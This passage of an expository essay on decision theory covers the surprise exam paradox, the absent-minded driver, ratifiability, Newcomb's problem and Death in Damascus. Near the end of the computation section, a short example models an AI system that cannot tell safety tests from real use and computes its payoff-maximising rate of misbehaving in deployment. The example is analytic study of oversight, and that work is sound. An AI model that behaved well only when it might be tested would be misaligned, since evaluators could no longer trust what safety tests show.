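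The philosopher Roy Sorensen has treated the students' argument as the same as the one for defecting in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Chow disagrees, and seems right to, because the students reach a contradiction, whereas constant defection is an unwelcome but consistent conclusion. Chow traces the contradiction to self-reference. If "surprise" meant only that nobody can deduce the date from the fact that there will be an examination this week, the students could exclude Friday but no other day. To exclude Thursday as well, they need the promise of surprise as a premise, so they must read the announcement as "you cannot deduce the date from this very announcement". Frederic Fitch wrote such a sentence in formal logic for a two-day week, using Gödel's technique for self-reference, and proved it false. The teacher presumably meant something weaker, which could be true and turned out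 to be true.

The difficulty is clearest when the week has only one day and the teacher announces, "There will be an examination tomorrow, but you do not know that." This may well be true, but the students cannot know it. The logician Raymond Smullyan observed that the teacher is right only if the student doubts her. Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla (2008), in *The surprise exam paradox, rationality, and pragmatics*, see a resemblance to Binmore's objection. A student who reaches Thursday evening without an examination is in Ben's position after Ann has passed. Something he relied on may be false, and the backward argument assumed he would keep relying on it.

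In *To give a surprise exam, use game theory* (1998), Elliott Sober located the mistake in the step that gives the last day a probability of zero. He modelled the problem as matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they don't. Each day the teacher holds the examination or waits, the students predict which, and the winner takes one point from the loser. Suppose the week has two days, and an examination not held on the first must be held on the second. The students are then bound to predict correctly on the second day. If the teacher always chose the first day to avoid this, they would predict that too, and she would lose a point. Her best plan is to choose each day with probability 1/2, which stops the students from being sure of the first day and reduces her average loss to half a point. The students' best plan is to predict an examination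 on the first day with probability 3/4, so she surprises them one time in eight, always on the first day.

The problem depends on how predictions are scored, because students who faced no penalty for false alarms could predict an examination every morning and never be surprised. Sober distinguishes prudential and evidential versions of the problem, and in both the teacher should not rule out the last day. Chow reports a calculation by Karl Narveson that also supports this. Narveson measured surprise by how improbable the examination was on the day it came, and looked for the probabilities that maximise average surprise. For a five-day week, these are about 16%, 17%, 17%, 18% and 32% from Monday to Friday, so the examination is most likely on Friday, even though that is the only day when it would be no surprise.

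A small chance of a mistake by the teacher also prevents the students from taking their first step, which is to rule out the last day. Suppose there is a 5% chance that no examination comes, perhaps because she forgets, and that the five days are otherwise equally likely. Each day then has a probability of 0.19. Each evening, if there has been no examination yet, the students can calculate the chance of one the next day by dividing 0.19 by the total probability of the remaining possibilities, including no examination at all.

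| Evening | Probability of an examination the next day |
|---|---|
| Sunday | 0.19 / 1.00 = 19% |
| Monday | 0.19 / 0.81 = 23% |
| Tuesday | 0.19 / 0.62 = 31% |
| Wednesday | 0.19 / 0.43 = 44% |
| Thursday | 0.19 / 0.24 = 79% |

If there has been no examination by Thursday evening, the students are fairly confident, but not certain, that it will be on Friday. They therefore cannot rule out a surprise examination on Friday, which is the first step of the argument. Any positive chance that the teacher will forget the examination has this effect, provided that "surprise" means the absence of certainty.

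A stricter definition of "surprise" requires more doubt about whether the examination will happen. Suppose that an examination is a surprise only if the students thought it less than 50% likely. A Friday examination, at 79%, would not qualify. If the students trust the promise of surprise completely, they rule out Friday, so by Wednesday evening the only possibilities left are Thursday and no examination. The probability of Thursday is then 0.19/0.24, again 79%, so they rule out Thursday too, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier day. To stop the argument at the first step, the initial probability of no examination must exceed 1/6.

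## The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) consider a decision-maker who, unlike a player in the centipede game, cannot tell which move he has reached. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads into a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second takes him home, which is worth 4. If he drives past both, he will spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The intersections look the same, and when he comes to one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this while he is still in the bar.

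A decision-maker has imperfect recall if he loses information he once had. Most forgetting is milder than the driver's. A card player who forgets what she discarded may still know that this is her third turn, whereas the driver doesn't know whether he has had a turn. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absent-mindedness, and define it as being unable to tell apart two points on the same path. A driver with a good memory can still be absent-minded, since he may picture every intersection perfectly but be unable to work out that he is at the seventeenth. The decision-maker can also be an organisation that gives the same simple instructions to several agents, none of whom knows whether a colleague has already acted.

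Because the driver cannot tell the intersections apart, his plan has to be the same for both. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. He does better if he tosses a suitably weighted coin at each intersection. Suppose he continues with probability p each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

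The slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3. The table shows how nine trips turn out on average under this plan.

| Where the trip ends | Trips | Total payoff | Intersections reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit (dangerous area) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Second exit (home) | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Motel | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| All trips | 9 | 12 | 15 |

### Second thoughts on the road

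The driver chooses a plan in the bar, which is the planning stage, and has to act on it at an intersection, which is the action stage. Piccione and Rubinstein argue that he then has a reason to drop the plan, even though his preferences have not changed and he always knew that he would reach an intersection.

The problem is easiest to see when the driver can't flip a coin. He leaves the bar planning to continue, which is his best plan. At an intersection, he reasons that a driver with this plan passes both, so he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 and continuing only 1, so he wants to exit. But if he is a driver who exits, he can't have passed an intersection already, so this must be the first one and he should continue.

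Coins don't remove the difficulty. Of the 15 intersections in the table, nine are first ones, so a driver who follows the best plan and finds himself at an intersection should give a probability of 9/15 = 3/5 to its being the first. Suppose that he may now choose a new probability q of continuing, both here and at any later intersection. His expected payoff is

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4(1 − q) + q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q²,

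which is highest at q = 1/3. By this calculation, keeping to 2/3 is worth 1.6 and switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8.

He will not get 1.8, because the calculation assumes that a driver at the second intersection followed the old plan at the first. A driver who reasons this way at the second intersection will have reasoned the same way at the first. If he continues with probability 1/3 at both, he earns 1 per trip on average, the same as he would by always continuing.

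Even the figure of 1.6 is odd, since the same plan was worth 4/3 in the bar. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that the driver would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip before he set out, but would refuse it at the first intersection he came to. The difference comes from how the payoffs in the table are averaged. The nine trips have a total payoff of 12, which is 4/3 per trip. Averaging over the 15 intersections they pass through counts every trip that pays anything twice, because each of those trips passes through two intersections. That doubles the total to 24, and 24/15 is 1.6.

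### One act or the whole plan

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the two stages call for different considerations but deny that they conflict. They object that a driver at one intersection controls only what he does there. He can expect to reason the same way at the other intersection, but he cannot change what he decides there. So he should take as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, and ask whether one act is better than the other at this one.

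If he is at the first intersection and continues, he will get home with probability 1/3 and reach the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2 on average. His two options therefore have these values:

- Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6
- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Exiting and continuing are equally good for the driver, so no mixture of them is better, and he has no reason to give up his plan. In this problem, the two acts are equally good only if he expects to continue with probability 2/3. He does better by exiting if he expects to continue more often than that, and by continuing if he expects to do so less often.

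The best plan always passes this test, but bad plans sometimes pass too. For example, if the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2, the best plan is to always continue, which earns 2. But a driver who plans to exit knows that he must be at the first intersection, and if he continued just this once, he would exit at the second and get 0. So he exits and gets 1. Rare slips don't change his choice, because continuing on purpose is better only if he expects to drive past each exit by accident with a probability ε above 1/4.

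In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) question the assumption behind the test. They ask why a driver should treat a change in his present act as a one-off event rather than as evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. CDT and EDT disagree on the same question in the prisoner's dilemma between similar players. Piccione and Rubinstein also insist that a driver who cannot randomize deserves an answer. The test gives him none, because whichever act he expects to take, the other is worth more. Exiting is worth 2 and continuing 1 if he expects to continue, while continuing is worth 4 and exiting 0 if he expects to exit.

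### Slips at the wheel

Now take away the coin and let the driver make mistakes. He plans to continue at both intersections, which would earn him 1, but at each one he turns off by accident with probability ε. If the slips are independent, he continues with probability 1 − ε each time. Putting p = 1 − ε into the formula for the expected payoff gives

4(1 − ε) − 3(1 − ε)² = 1 + 2ε − 3ε².

The driver's payoff rises to 4/3 at ε = 1/3, where his mistakes make him behave exactly as the best plan would. He earns less than a driver who follows the same plan without mistakes only if he slips more than two-thirds of the time.

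Suppose instead that a single cause produces both slips. For example, with probability ε he leaves the bar wrongly believing that he had decided to exit, so he turns off at the first intersection and gets 0. Otherwise he makes no mistake and gets 1. His expected payoff is 1 − ε, which falls as the slip rate rises.

| Slip rate ε | Independent slips | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1.09 | 0.95 |
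| 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.33 |

This is because an independent slip changes one act and leaves the other as planned. If a driver plans to continue, a single mistaken exit lowers his payoff by 1 at the first intersection and raises it by 3 at the second. With a chance ε of each slip, the net gain is about 2ε. The −3ε² term accounts for trips on which he would have slipped at the second intersection but had already exited at the first. A shared slip changes both acts, which amounts to switching his plan from always continuing to always exiting. He then leaves at the first intersection and never reaches the second, where exiting would have helped him.

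Most real causes of error lie between these extremes. Let d be the probability that the driver would slip at the second intersection but not at the first. He then earns 1 − ε + 3d, so slips help him if d is greater than ε/3. If he always slipped at exactly one intersection, and was equally likely to slip at either, ε and d would both be 1/2 and he would earn 2. No plan can give him that much, because it cannot make his act at one intersection depend on his act at the other.

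A single coin toss in the bar has the same defect as a shared slip. If the driver uses it to decide whether to exit at both intersections or at neither, with a 1/3 chance of exiting, he earns 2/3 instead of the 4/3 he would earn by randomising separately at each intersection with the same chance. With perfect recall, randomising once at the start is equivalent to randomising separately at each choice. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) note that this equivalence does not hold under imperfect recall, and that a finite game may then have no equilibrium if players randomise separately. John Isbell had shown in 1957 that a single decision-maker must be absent-minded for randomising along the way to beat every plan without randomisation.

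A driver who has a coin and knows his slip rate can correct for independent slips. Suppose each slip turns the act he intended into the other one. At a slip rate of 5%, he should aim to continue with probability 0.685, because he will then actually continue with probability 2/3 and lose nothing. The correction works up to a slip rate of 1/3. He can't fully correct for shared slips, which reverse both of his acts together. If the chance of a shared slip is 5%, his best aim is to continue with probability 0.65, for an expected payoff of about 1.32.

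Without a coin, the driver had no stable answer, but payoff-sensitive errors also give him one. Suppose he follows the logit rule with λ = 1 and knows this about himself. He then expects to continue with a probability of about 0.58. Given that expectation, continuing is better than exiting by just enough that the rule makes him continue 58% of the time. He earns about 1.31, close to the best possible, without planning to randomise.

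A driver might also make the opposite mistake, planning to exit but sometimes passing an intersection without noticing it. He gets home if he misses only the first, and reaches the motel if he misses both. This plan beats always continuing if four times the probability of missing only the first, plus the probability of missing both, is more than 1. If the lapses are independent, he would have to miss each intersection more than a third of the time. In this version, seeing an intersection gives him no reason to change his plan. He learns that he won't miss both, but both plans would have taken him to the motel in that case, so ruling it out doesn't affect which plan is better.

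### Sleeping Beauty and the answer 0.53

The driver's belief about where he is depends on a rule for counting intersections, and philosophers dispute the same kind of rule in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, "halfers" say she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, as she did beforehand. "Thirders" say 1/3, because over many repetitions only about a third of wakings follow heads.

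Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver* that the driver's paradox arises only for thirders. The probability of 3/5 for the first intersection comes from counting intersections, as thirders count wakings in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A halfer keeps the probabilities he assigned in the bar to the three destinations, and splits the probability of each trip that reaches the second intersection equally between the two intersections. Under the best plan, he gives the first intersection a probability of 2/3. On the road, he still values continuing with probability p at 4p − 3p², so he still prefers p = 2/3.

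But the halfer must also accept a strange belief about coins. Suppose the driver tosses a fair coin to decide whether to continue, and somebody tells him before the toss that he is at the first intersection. As a halfer, he must give a probability of only 1/3 to the coin landing on "continue", although he has not tossed it yet.

A thirder who reasons by EDT reaches a different answer. He assumes that whatever probability b he chooses now, he also chooses at the other intersection, and he lets his belief about where he is vary with b. His expected payoff is then

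(8b − 6b²)/(1 + b).

This has its maximum at b = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, where it equals 1.67. The numerator is twice the expected payoff per trip and the denominator is the expected number of intersections per trip, so the rule maximises the average payoff per intersection. Under this rule the driver exits a little more often than under the best plan, because exiting early reduces the number of intersections over which the payoff is averaged.

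Philosophers who defend 0.53 reject the premise that the driver learns nothing on the road. At an intersection, he can rule out having already turned off towards the dangerous area. They support this way of updating with a Dutch book against a driver who follows the 2/3 plan and whose probability of avoiding the dangerous area stays at 2/3 on the road. Each bet looks favourable to him when offered, but together the bets guarantee a loss.

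| Bet | If he avoids the dangerous area | If he doesn't | Value to him when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the bar | wins $18 | loses $33 | +$1.00 |
| At every intersection | loses $10 each time | wins $30 | +$3.33 |
| Total for the trip | loses $2 | loses $3 | |

If he avoids the area, he passes through two intersections and so takes the second bet twice. A thirder would refuse that bet. Of the 15 intersections in the first table, 12 belong to trips that avoid the area, so he puts the probability that he is on such a trip at 4/5 and expects to lose $2 on the bet.

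The argument is a good one about bets, but it doesn't settle how to drive, because the bookmaker pays at every intersection while the driver gets the payoff from the route only once per trip. A driver can use 4/5 to price bets and still follow the 2/3 plan. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry, separates the two questions by considering a passenger who has no say in the route. A fair coin toss at each intersection determines whether the car exits. The passenger may buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. The ticket is a bad buy at the start, when it is worth $25. But if he buys one at every intersection he reaches, he gains $5 per trip on average, because the ticket is still worth $25 at the first intersection and $50 at the second. His willingness to buy on the road is consistent with his refusal at the start, and it gives him no reason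 to prefer a different route.

Defenders of 0.53 accept that a driver who could commit himself in the bar should choose 2/3. They compare that driver to a passenger, and say that a driver who really chooses on the road should use the beliefs he has there. But the table shows that using those beliefs in this way predictably loses him money.

| How the driver chooses at an intersection | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
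|---|---|---|
| Keeps the best plan, or tests one act at a time | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Maximises the average per intersection | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Adopts the only plan he would never want to reset | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Resets the 2/3 plan wherever he is | 1/3 | 1.00 |

The 4/9 figure comes from an approach that Barton Lipman described. A driver who continues with probability 4/9 believes he is at the first intersection with probability 9/13. Given that belief, continuing with probability 4/9 is also his best new plan for the rest of the road. He therefore has no reason to change his plan, though he would earn more on average by tossing a fair coin at each intersection.

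Others change the model. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) argues that a well-formed decision problem never brings the same decision-maker to the same decision point twice. He replaces the driver with two agents who share the payoff, and chance decides which of them reaches the highway first. If both use the same rule, the only equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. This gives an expected payoff of 2, which the driver himself can't achieve, and Piccione and Rubinstein take this as a sign that Gilboa has described a different situation. Halpern proposed that the driver reconsiders only at the first intersection, which also leads to continuing with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein object that rechecking and confirming his plan tells the driver nothing about where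 he is.

*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) calls Gilboa's condition the Heraclitus property, presumably after the saying that nobody steps into the same river twice. It also distinguishes the driver's story from the usual model of it, and finds nothing in the story itself that conflicts with classical decision theory. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* shows that the two stages do not agree in some variants with a less tidy information structure. In these variants, the best plan fails the test of one act at a time, and a driver with more information may do worse than one with less.

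Piccione and Rubinstein ended the exchange still unsure how to resolve their example. But for a driver who wants the highest average payoff per trip, the plan made in the bar is best by construction, and the arguments for abandoning it show only that some ways of using beliefs while driving are unreliable.

### Absent-minded students

Testing this in a laboratory requires people who forget that they have already chosen. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller avoided the problem in 2002 by following Gilboa and giving the two intersections to different people. When the researchers kept changing the pairs, behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which both players randomise. In fixed pairs, one player learned to exit and the other to continue.

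Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, used distraction. They approached students in busy places such as the student union at the University of Arkansas and gave them handheld computers. In each of 30 five-second periods, a student saw a road map with three payoffs and chose whether to stay or exit, while also matching letters for 10 cents each. Every map appeared twice, and the first choice applied to the first exit and the second choice to the second. In a memory test afterwards, the 54 students identified an average of 7.5 of 14 maps correctly, when guessing would have given 7. The students then chose again for four of the maps, without time pressure and with a single choice applying to both exits.

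On the map closest to the original problem, with payoffs of $1, $5 and $2, 65% of the students took the first exit. More than half of the students had planned to stay but took the first exit when they had to act. This switch resembles the paradox but may have another cause, because many students also exited on a map with payoffs of $2, $5 and $4, where Piccione and Rubinstein's reasoning gives no reason to exit. The students also couldn't randomise at the planning stage, so it could not reveal their best plan.

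On the $1, $5, $2 map, most students made the same choice at both intersections, which made them less likely to reach the $5. At the first showing 65% exited, and at the second 65% did. If the two choices had been unrelated, about 23% would have reached the $5 by staying on the road first and then exiting, but only 14% did.

Levati, Uhl and Zultan (*Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, 2013) let people randomise in both stages. Their 144 students in Jena filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew a ball at each intersection. In the planning stage, one urn served for both intersections. In the action stage, each map came up twice among 144 decisions, and students filled a new urn each time. The first urn was for the first intersection in half the sessions, while in the rest chance decided which urn went with which intersection, so a good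 memory could not help. Half of each group also had to guess which intersection they were at.

Students planned to continue more often than they did on the road, in all ten problems where Piccione and Rubinstein predict a gap and in all four groups. One of these problems multiplies the original payoffs by ten. Its best plan is to continue 67% of the time, but a driver who revised that plan on the road would continue 33% of the time.

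| Sessions | Planned to continue | Continued on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 77% | 53% |
| Fixed order, with guesses | 78% | 44% |
| Random order | 80% | 76% |
| Random order, with guesses | 74% | 69% |

Levati and colleagues conclude that people who cannot commit themselves do deviate from their plans, but the cause is less certain. In the fixed-order sessions, students knew that later maps were more likely to be repeats, which gave them good reason to exit more often as the session went on. Random order removed that reason, and most of the gap between plans and choices disappeared in this problem. The paradox may explain little of the remaining gap. As Levati and colleagues suggest, people partly behave as if they knew where they were. Students in the random-order sessions continued 75% of the time when they guessed that they were at the first intersection and 59% when they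 guessed the second, although their guesses were no more accurate than a coin toss.

### Bargaining and computation

Losing count can also be an advantage against an opponent who knows about it. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, Wittbrodt (2026) studies two parties who have a fixed number of rounds to agree on one of two deals, and who both get nothing if time runs out. They prefer different deals. One party makes all the offers, and the other can only accept or reject them. When both can count the rounds, the proposer gets her favourite deal at once by backward induction, since the respondent would accept anything in the last round. A respondent who doesn't know which round it is can't use backward induction.

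In an example with two rounds and no penalty for delay, each deal is worth 3 to the party who prefers it and 1 to the other. One equilibrium still gives the proposer her favourite deal immediately, and another gives the respondent his. In a third, both randomise. The respondent accepts the proposer's favourite deal a third of the time. She offers it in the first round and, if he rejects it, offers his favourite in the second round with probability 40%. The respondent then expects about 1.27 and the proposer 1.67, compared with 1 and 3 in the first equilibrium, and the negotiation fails 27% of the time. Wittbrodt proves that the equilibria are the same if the respondent instead commits in advance to one probability of accepting in every round. So the model also fits a committee with a fixed mandate, even if its members know which round it is. The respondent's advantage is weaker if the proposer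 can offer any division of a sum of money, because she can then make small concessions early.

Good plans are hard to compute in larger problems. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) shows how to transform any game without absent-minded players into one in which players forget only their own past acts. Fast methods exist for such games, although the transformed game may be much larger. With absent-mindedness, finding the best plan means maximizing a polynomial, as with 4p − 3p², but usually one with many variables and many peaks.

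In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 61 such problems, some with more than ten million positions. Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the true maximum, finished only 28% of them. The other methods looked for CDT equilibria, the paper's name for plans that pass Aumann, Hart and Perry's test. Regret matching, which repeatedly shifts probability towards acts that would have done better so far, did particularly well. One version of it finished 90% of the problems without tuning. It often found better plans than ordinary gradient descent, which finished 72%.

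Some of the problems concern an AI system that cannot tell a safety test from real use. In a simple case, the system gets 10 for misbehaving in real use and 1 for behaving well, and it gets nothing if it misbehaves in a test. The tester runs a first test with probability 4/5, and after a pass runs a second with the same probability. If the system behaves well with probability x, its expected payoff is

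(0.2 + 0.16x + 0.64x²)(10 − 9x).

The system's best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43. Always misbehaving is worth only 2, but a system that always misbehaves would not gain on average by changing a single act. One good act would lose 1.8 on average, because the situation may already be real. It would gain only 1.6 from getting through a first test, because the system would misbehave in the second test if there was one. A method that checks one act at a time can therefore stop at constant misbehaviour.

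## Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus when choice and act can come apart

Aumann, Hart and Perry tested the absent-minded driver's plan by supposing that the driver follows it and asking whether a different act at one intersection would be better. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already set out much the same test for one-off choices in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. Jeffrey was a leading defender of EDT and, according to Joyce (2007) in *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?*, long wanted a theory of choice without explicitly causal notions. Newcomb's problem was awkward for him because EDT recommended taking one box, and he came to think that taking both was right.

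### Ratifiable choices

Jeffrey's solution was to separate the choice from the act. A choice almost always leads to the act it selects, but an agent who has decided to take one box might still pick up both by mistake. She can therefore suppose that she has made a certain choice and compare all the acts on that supposition, including those she would do only by accident. A choice is ratifiable if, on the supposition that it has been made, the act it selects looks at least as good as any other. Jeffrey summarised the idea as "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen" (quoted in Sobel 1986, *Metatickles and Ratificationism*).

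In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the predictor foresees the agent's choice with 95% accuracy and that slips have nothing to do with the prediction. Then the million is there with probability 0.95 if she chooses one box and 0.05 if she chooses both, whether or not she slips.

| Supposed choice | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $950,000 | $951,000 |
| Both boxes | $50,000 | $51,000 |

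EDT compares the top left figure with the bottom right one and recommends one box. Jeffrey's test compares the figures within each row. Choosing one box is not ratifiable, because an agent who has made that choice would do $1,000 better by picking up both. Choosing both is ratifiable, because an agent who has made that choice would lose $1,000 by leaving one behind.

The test also favours defection in the prisoner's dilemma between similar players. With the earlier payoffs and an 80% chance that the other prisoner makes the same choice, a player who has chosen to cooperate expects 2.4 from cooperating and 4.2 from defecting. A player who has chosen to defect expects 0.6 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. Defecting has the higher expected payoff in both cases, so only defection is ratifiable.

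The comparison requires some chance of a slip, however small, because otherwise the act she did not choose has no defined value. Suppose she slips with probability ε, independently of what the predictor did. After she chooses both boxes, she takes one box with probability ε, and she takes one box and finds the million with probability 0.05ε. The probability of finding the million given that she takes one box is therefore 0.05 for every ε above zero. Selten's trembles serve the same purpose in game theory.

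*A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs* (Shin, 1991) formalizes Jeffrey's idea, citing Selten's paper on trembles. It then shows that the same structure follows more directly from a theory of what the agent believes would happen if she acted otherwise. With suitable restrictions on those beliefs, Bayesian decision theory and CDT coincide. Selten's assumption that slips are independent is one such restriction, and the calculation above relies on it.

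*Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) defines ratifiability without relying on slips. The definition starts from the states of the world that the agent cannot influence, such as the contents of the box. It takes the probabilities of those states given that the agent does a certain act, and uses those same probabilities to value every other act. In Newcomb's problem this gives the same four figures. But somebody has to judge which facts the agent cannot influence, and Jeffrey had hoped to avoid causal judgements of that sort.

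### Slips that two prisoners share

Before his book was printed, Jeffrey gave up the idea that ratifiability solves every such problem, because of an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Suppose that whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision is likely to affect the other in the same way. A prisoner who decides to defect but finds himself cooperating should then suspect that the other has slipped too. His act gives him information about the other prisoner even when he already knows what he chose, so his choice no longer "screens off" his act.

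The payoffs determine how closely the slips must be linked. Suppose the two prisoners always make the same choice, slips are rare, and if one prisoner slips, the other also slips with probability r.

- After choosing to defect, a player gets about 1 by defecting. If he slips and cooperates, he expects 3r, which is more than 1 when r is above 1/3.
- After choosing to cooperate, he gets about 3 by cooperating. If he slips and defects, he expects 5 − 4r, which is less than 3 when r is above 1/2.

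So only defection is ratifiable when r is below 1/3, only cooperation is ratifiable when r is above 1/2, and neither is ratifiable when r is between 1/3 and 1/2. As with the two copies of one program, the overall rate of slips does not affect the result.

Jeffrey remained sure that defecting was right in van Fraassen's version, so he considered it a counterexample. A defender of EDT who already favours cooperating with a twin could accept the result.

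Sobel doubts that the example is plausible. Jeffrey's examples of slips were a stroke that prevents a prisoner from confessing and a dose of truth serum that makes him confess against his decision; a change of mind does not count. It is hard to see why a prisoner should think that he will have a stroke only if the other prisoner has one. But the example only needs to be possible, and linked slips are easier to imagine when the agents are programs.

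Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober defended EDT by arguing that a rational agent should regard the direction of her slips as random with respect to the outcome. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1988) formalizes a version of this condition as symmetric fallibility. In the prisoner's dilemma, it requires that when the other prisoner defects, I am as likely to choose cooperation but defect as to choose defection but cooperate. Van Fraassen's prisoners violate this condition because when one defects by accident, the other is likely to have done so too.

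Eells and Sober argued that an agent who expects outside forces to bring her act into line with the outcome, whatever she decides, has no real use for decision theory. The less use she has for it, the less it matters that EDT gives her bad advice. Armendt replies that this is true only in extreme cases. If slips happen 1% of the time, the choice still settles the act 99 times out of 100, however closely those slips match the other prisoner's. Armendt seems right, because an agent with a small chance of slipping still has a decision to make, so bad advice in such a case counts against EDT.

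Sobel thinks a different example is more damaging. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. He also believes that he is very suggestible, and that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast for him to notice, only when there is popcorn and always when there is. Going to the lobby for nothing would be worse than staying in his seat, so he should stay. But staying is not ratifiable by Jeffrey's test. If he decided to stay and found himself walking to the lobby anyway, the most likely cause would be the signal, so there would probably be popcorn and going would be better. If he decided to go, he would be nearly sure that there was popcorn, and an accident that stopped him would not change that belief. Going is therefore ratifiable, although he is almost certain that the popcorn has sold out. In this example, a slip is evidence about the popcorn only when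 he decides to stay and goes instead, and nothing about that seems contrived.

Another defence of EDT starts from the agent's knowledge of herself. Eells pointed out that whatever lets a predictor foresee a rational agent's choice must affect that choice through her beliefs and desires. If she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about what the box contains, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. Skyrms modelled the deliberation as a gradual process and found that it can leave her undecided. As she leans towards one-boxing, the evidential link between her act and the million weakens. She stays undecided when one-boxing raises the probability of the million by exactly 0.001, because the two acts are then equally good.

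Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) argues that the agent has no reason to stop thinking at that point, because she can still learn more about her own motives. If the link keeps weakening as she reflects, she becomes certain to take both boxes, sometimes after leaning towards taking one. Huttegger accepts that the argument fails for an agent who believes that something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule influences what she does, such as slips she shares with a twin. David Lewis had objected that this kind of defence helps only fully rational agents, and that a decision theory should also advise partly rational ones. Huttegger replies that we should compare theories in their best versions. That is reasonable for comparing EDT and CDT, but it doesn't tell an agent who slips what to do.

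### Predicting the plan and predicting the act

In Newcomb's problem, van Fraassen's objection becomes a question about what the predictor foresees. Suppose that an agent plans to take one box but takes both by accident with probability ε. If a perfect predictor foresees only the plan, the million is always there, and each slip adds the $1,000 from the transparent box. The plan is worth

1,000,000 + 1,000ε.

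If the predictor foresees the act, slips included, the agent finds the opaque box empty whenever her hand slips. The plan is then worth

1,000,000(1 − ε) + 1,000ε.

An agent who plans to take both boxes but sometimes takes only one by accident is in the opposite position. If the predictor foresees only her plan, each slip costs her $1,000. If it foresees her act, she gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 when she slips.

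| Plan and slip rate | Predictor foresees the plan | Predictor foresees the act |
|---|---|---|
| One box, no slips | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box, 1% | $1,000,010 | $990,010 |
| One box, 5% | $1,000,050 | $950,050 |
| Both boxes, no slips | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes, 1% | $990 | $10,990 |
| Both boxes, 5% | $950 | $50,950 |

Planning to take one box is better in both columns, as long as the agent slips less than half the time. This does not refute two-boxers, because in the left-hand column the one-boxer earns more when she fails to carry out her plan than when she carries it out.

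Ratifiability is much more sensitive to what the predictor foresees. Suppose the predictor always foresees the plan and foresees any slip with probability r. After choosing both boxes, an agent expects $1,000,000r if she slips and takes one, and $1,000 if she does not slip. So two-boxing stops being ratifiable once r is above 0.001. One-boxing becomes ratifiable at the same point, because a slip towards both boxes adds $1,000 but loses the million with probability r. A predictor that foresees just one slip in 500 is therefore enough to change the ratifiable choice from two-boxing to one-boxing, although CDT still recommends both boxes.

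### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced a problem in which the choice is unstable. Death will come for a man tomorrow, either in Damascus, where he is now, or in Aleppo. Death has already predicted where the man will be and will wait for him there. Neither choice is ratifiable, because once the man decides on a city, he has reason to think that Death will be there, so he should choose the other.

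A flawless planner dies whichever city he picks. If he slips with probability ε and Death foresees only the plan, he survives with probability ε, by accidentally going to the city he didn't choose. He does better still by tossing a fair coin. *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* notes that this gives him a 50% chance of survival unless Death can foresee how the coin will land.

| What Death foresees | Survival with a 5% slip rate | Survival with a fair coin |
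|---|---|---|
| The intended city, or that he will toss a coin | 5% | 50% |
| How often he ends up in each city, and picks the likelier one | 5% | 50% |
| How often he ends up in each city, and picks at random with the same odds | 9.5% | 50% |
| Where he will actually be | 0 | 0 |

The 9.5% is the chance that two independent draws disagree, 2 × 0.05 × 0.95. In Death in Damascus, it matters whether Death knows the man's actual destination or only the odds. In Newcomb's problem, the same difference in the predictor's knowledge doesn't change the average payoff, because the $1,000 is added to whatever the opaque box contains.

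The coin also makes the choice stable. If the man thinks it 60% likely that he will go to Aleppo, Death is more likely to be there, so Damascus looks safer and he becomes less inclined to go to Aleppo. At 50% he has no reason to lean either way. If he decides to toss the coin, neither city looks better than the toss.

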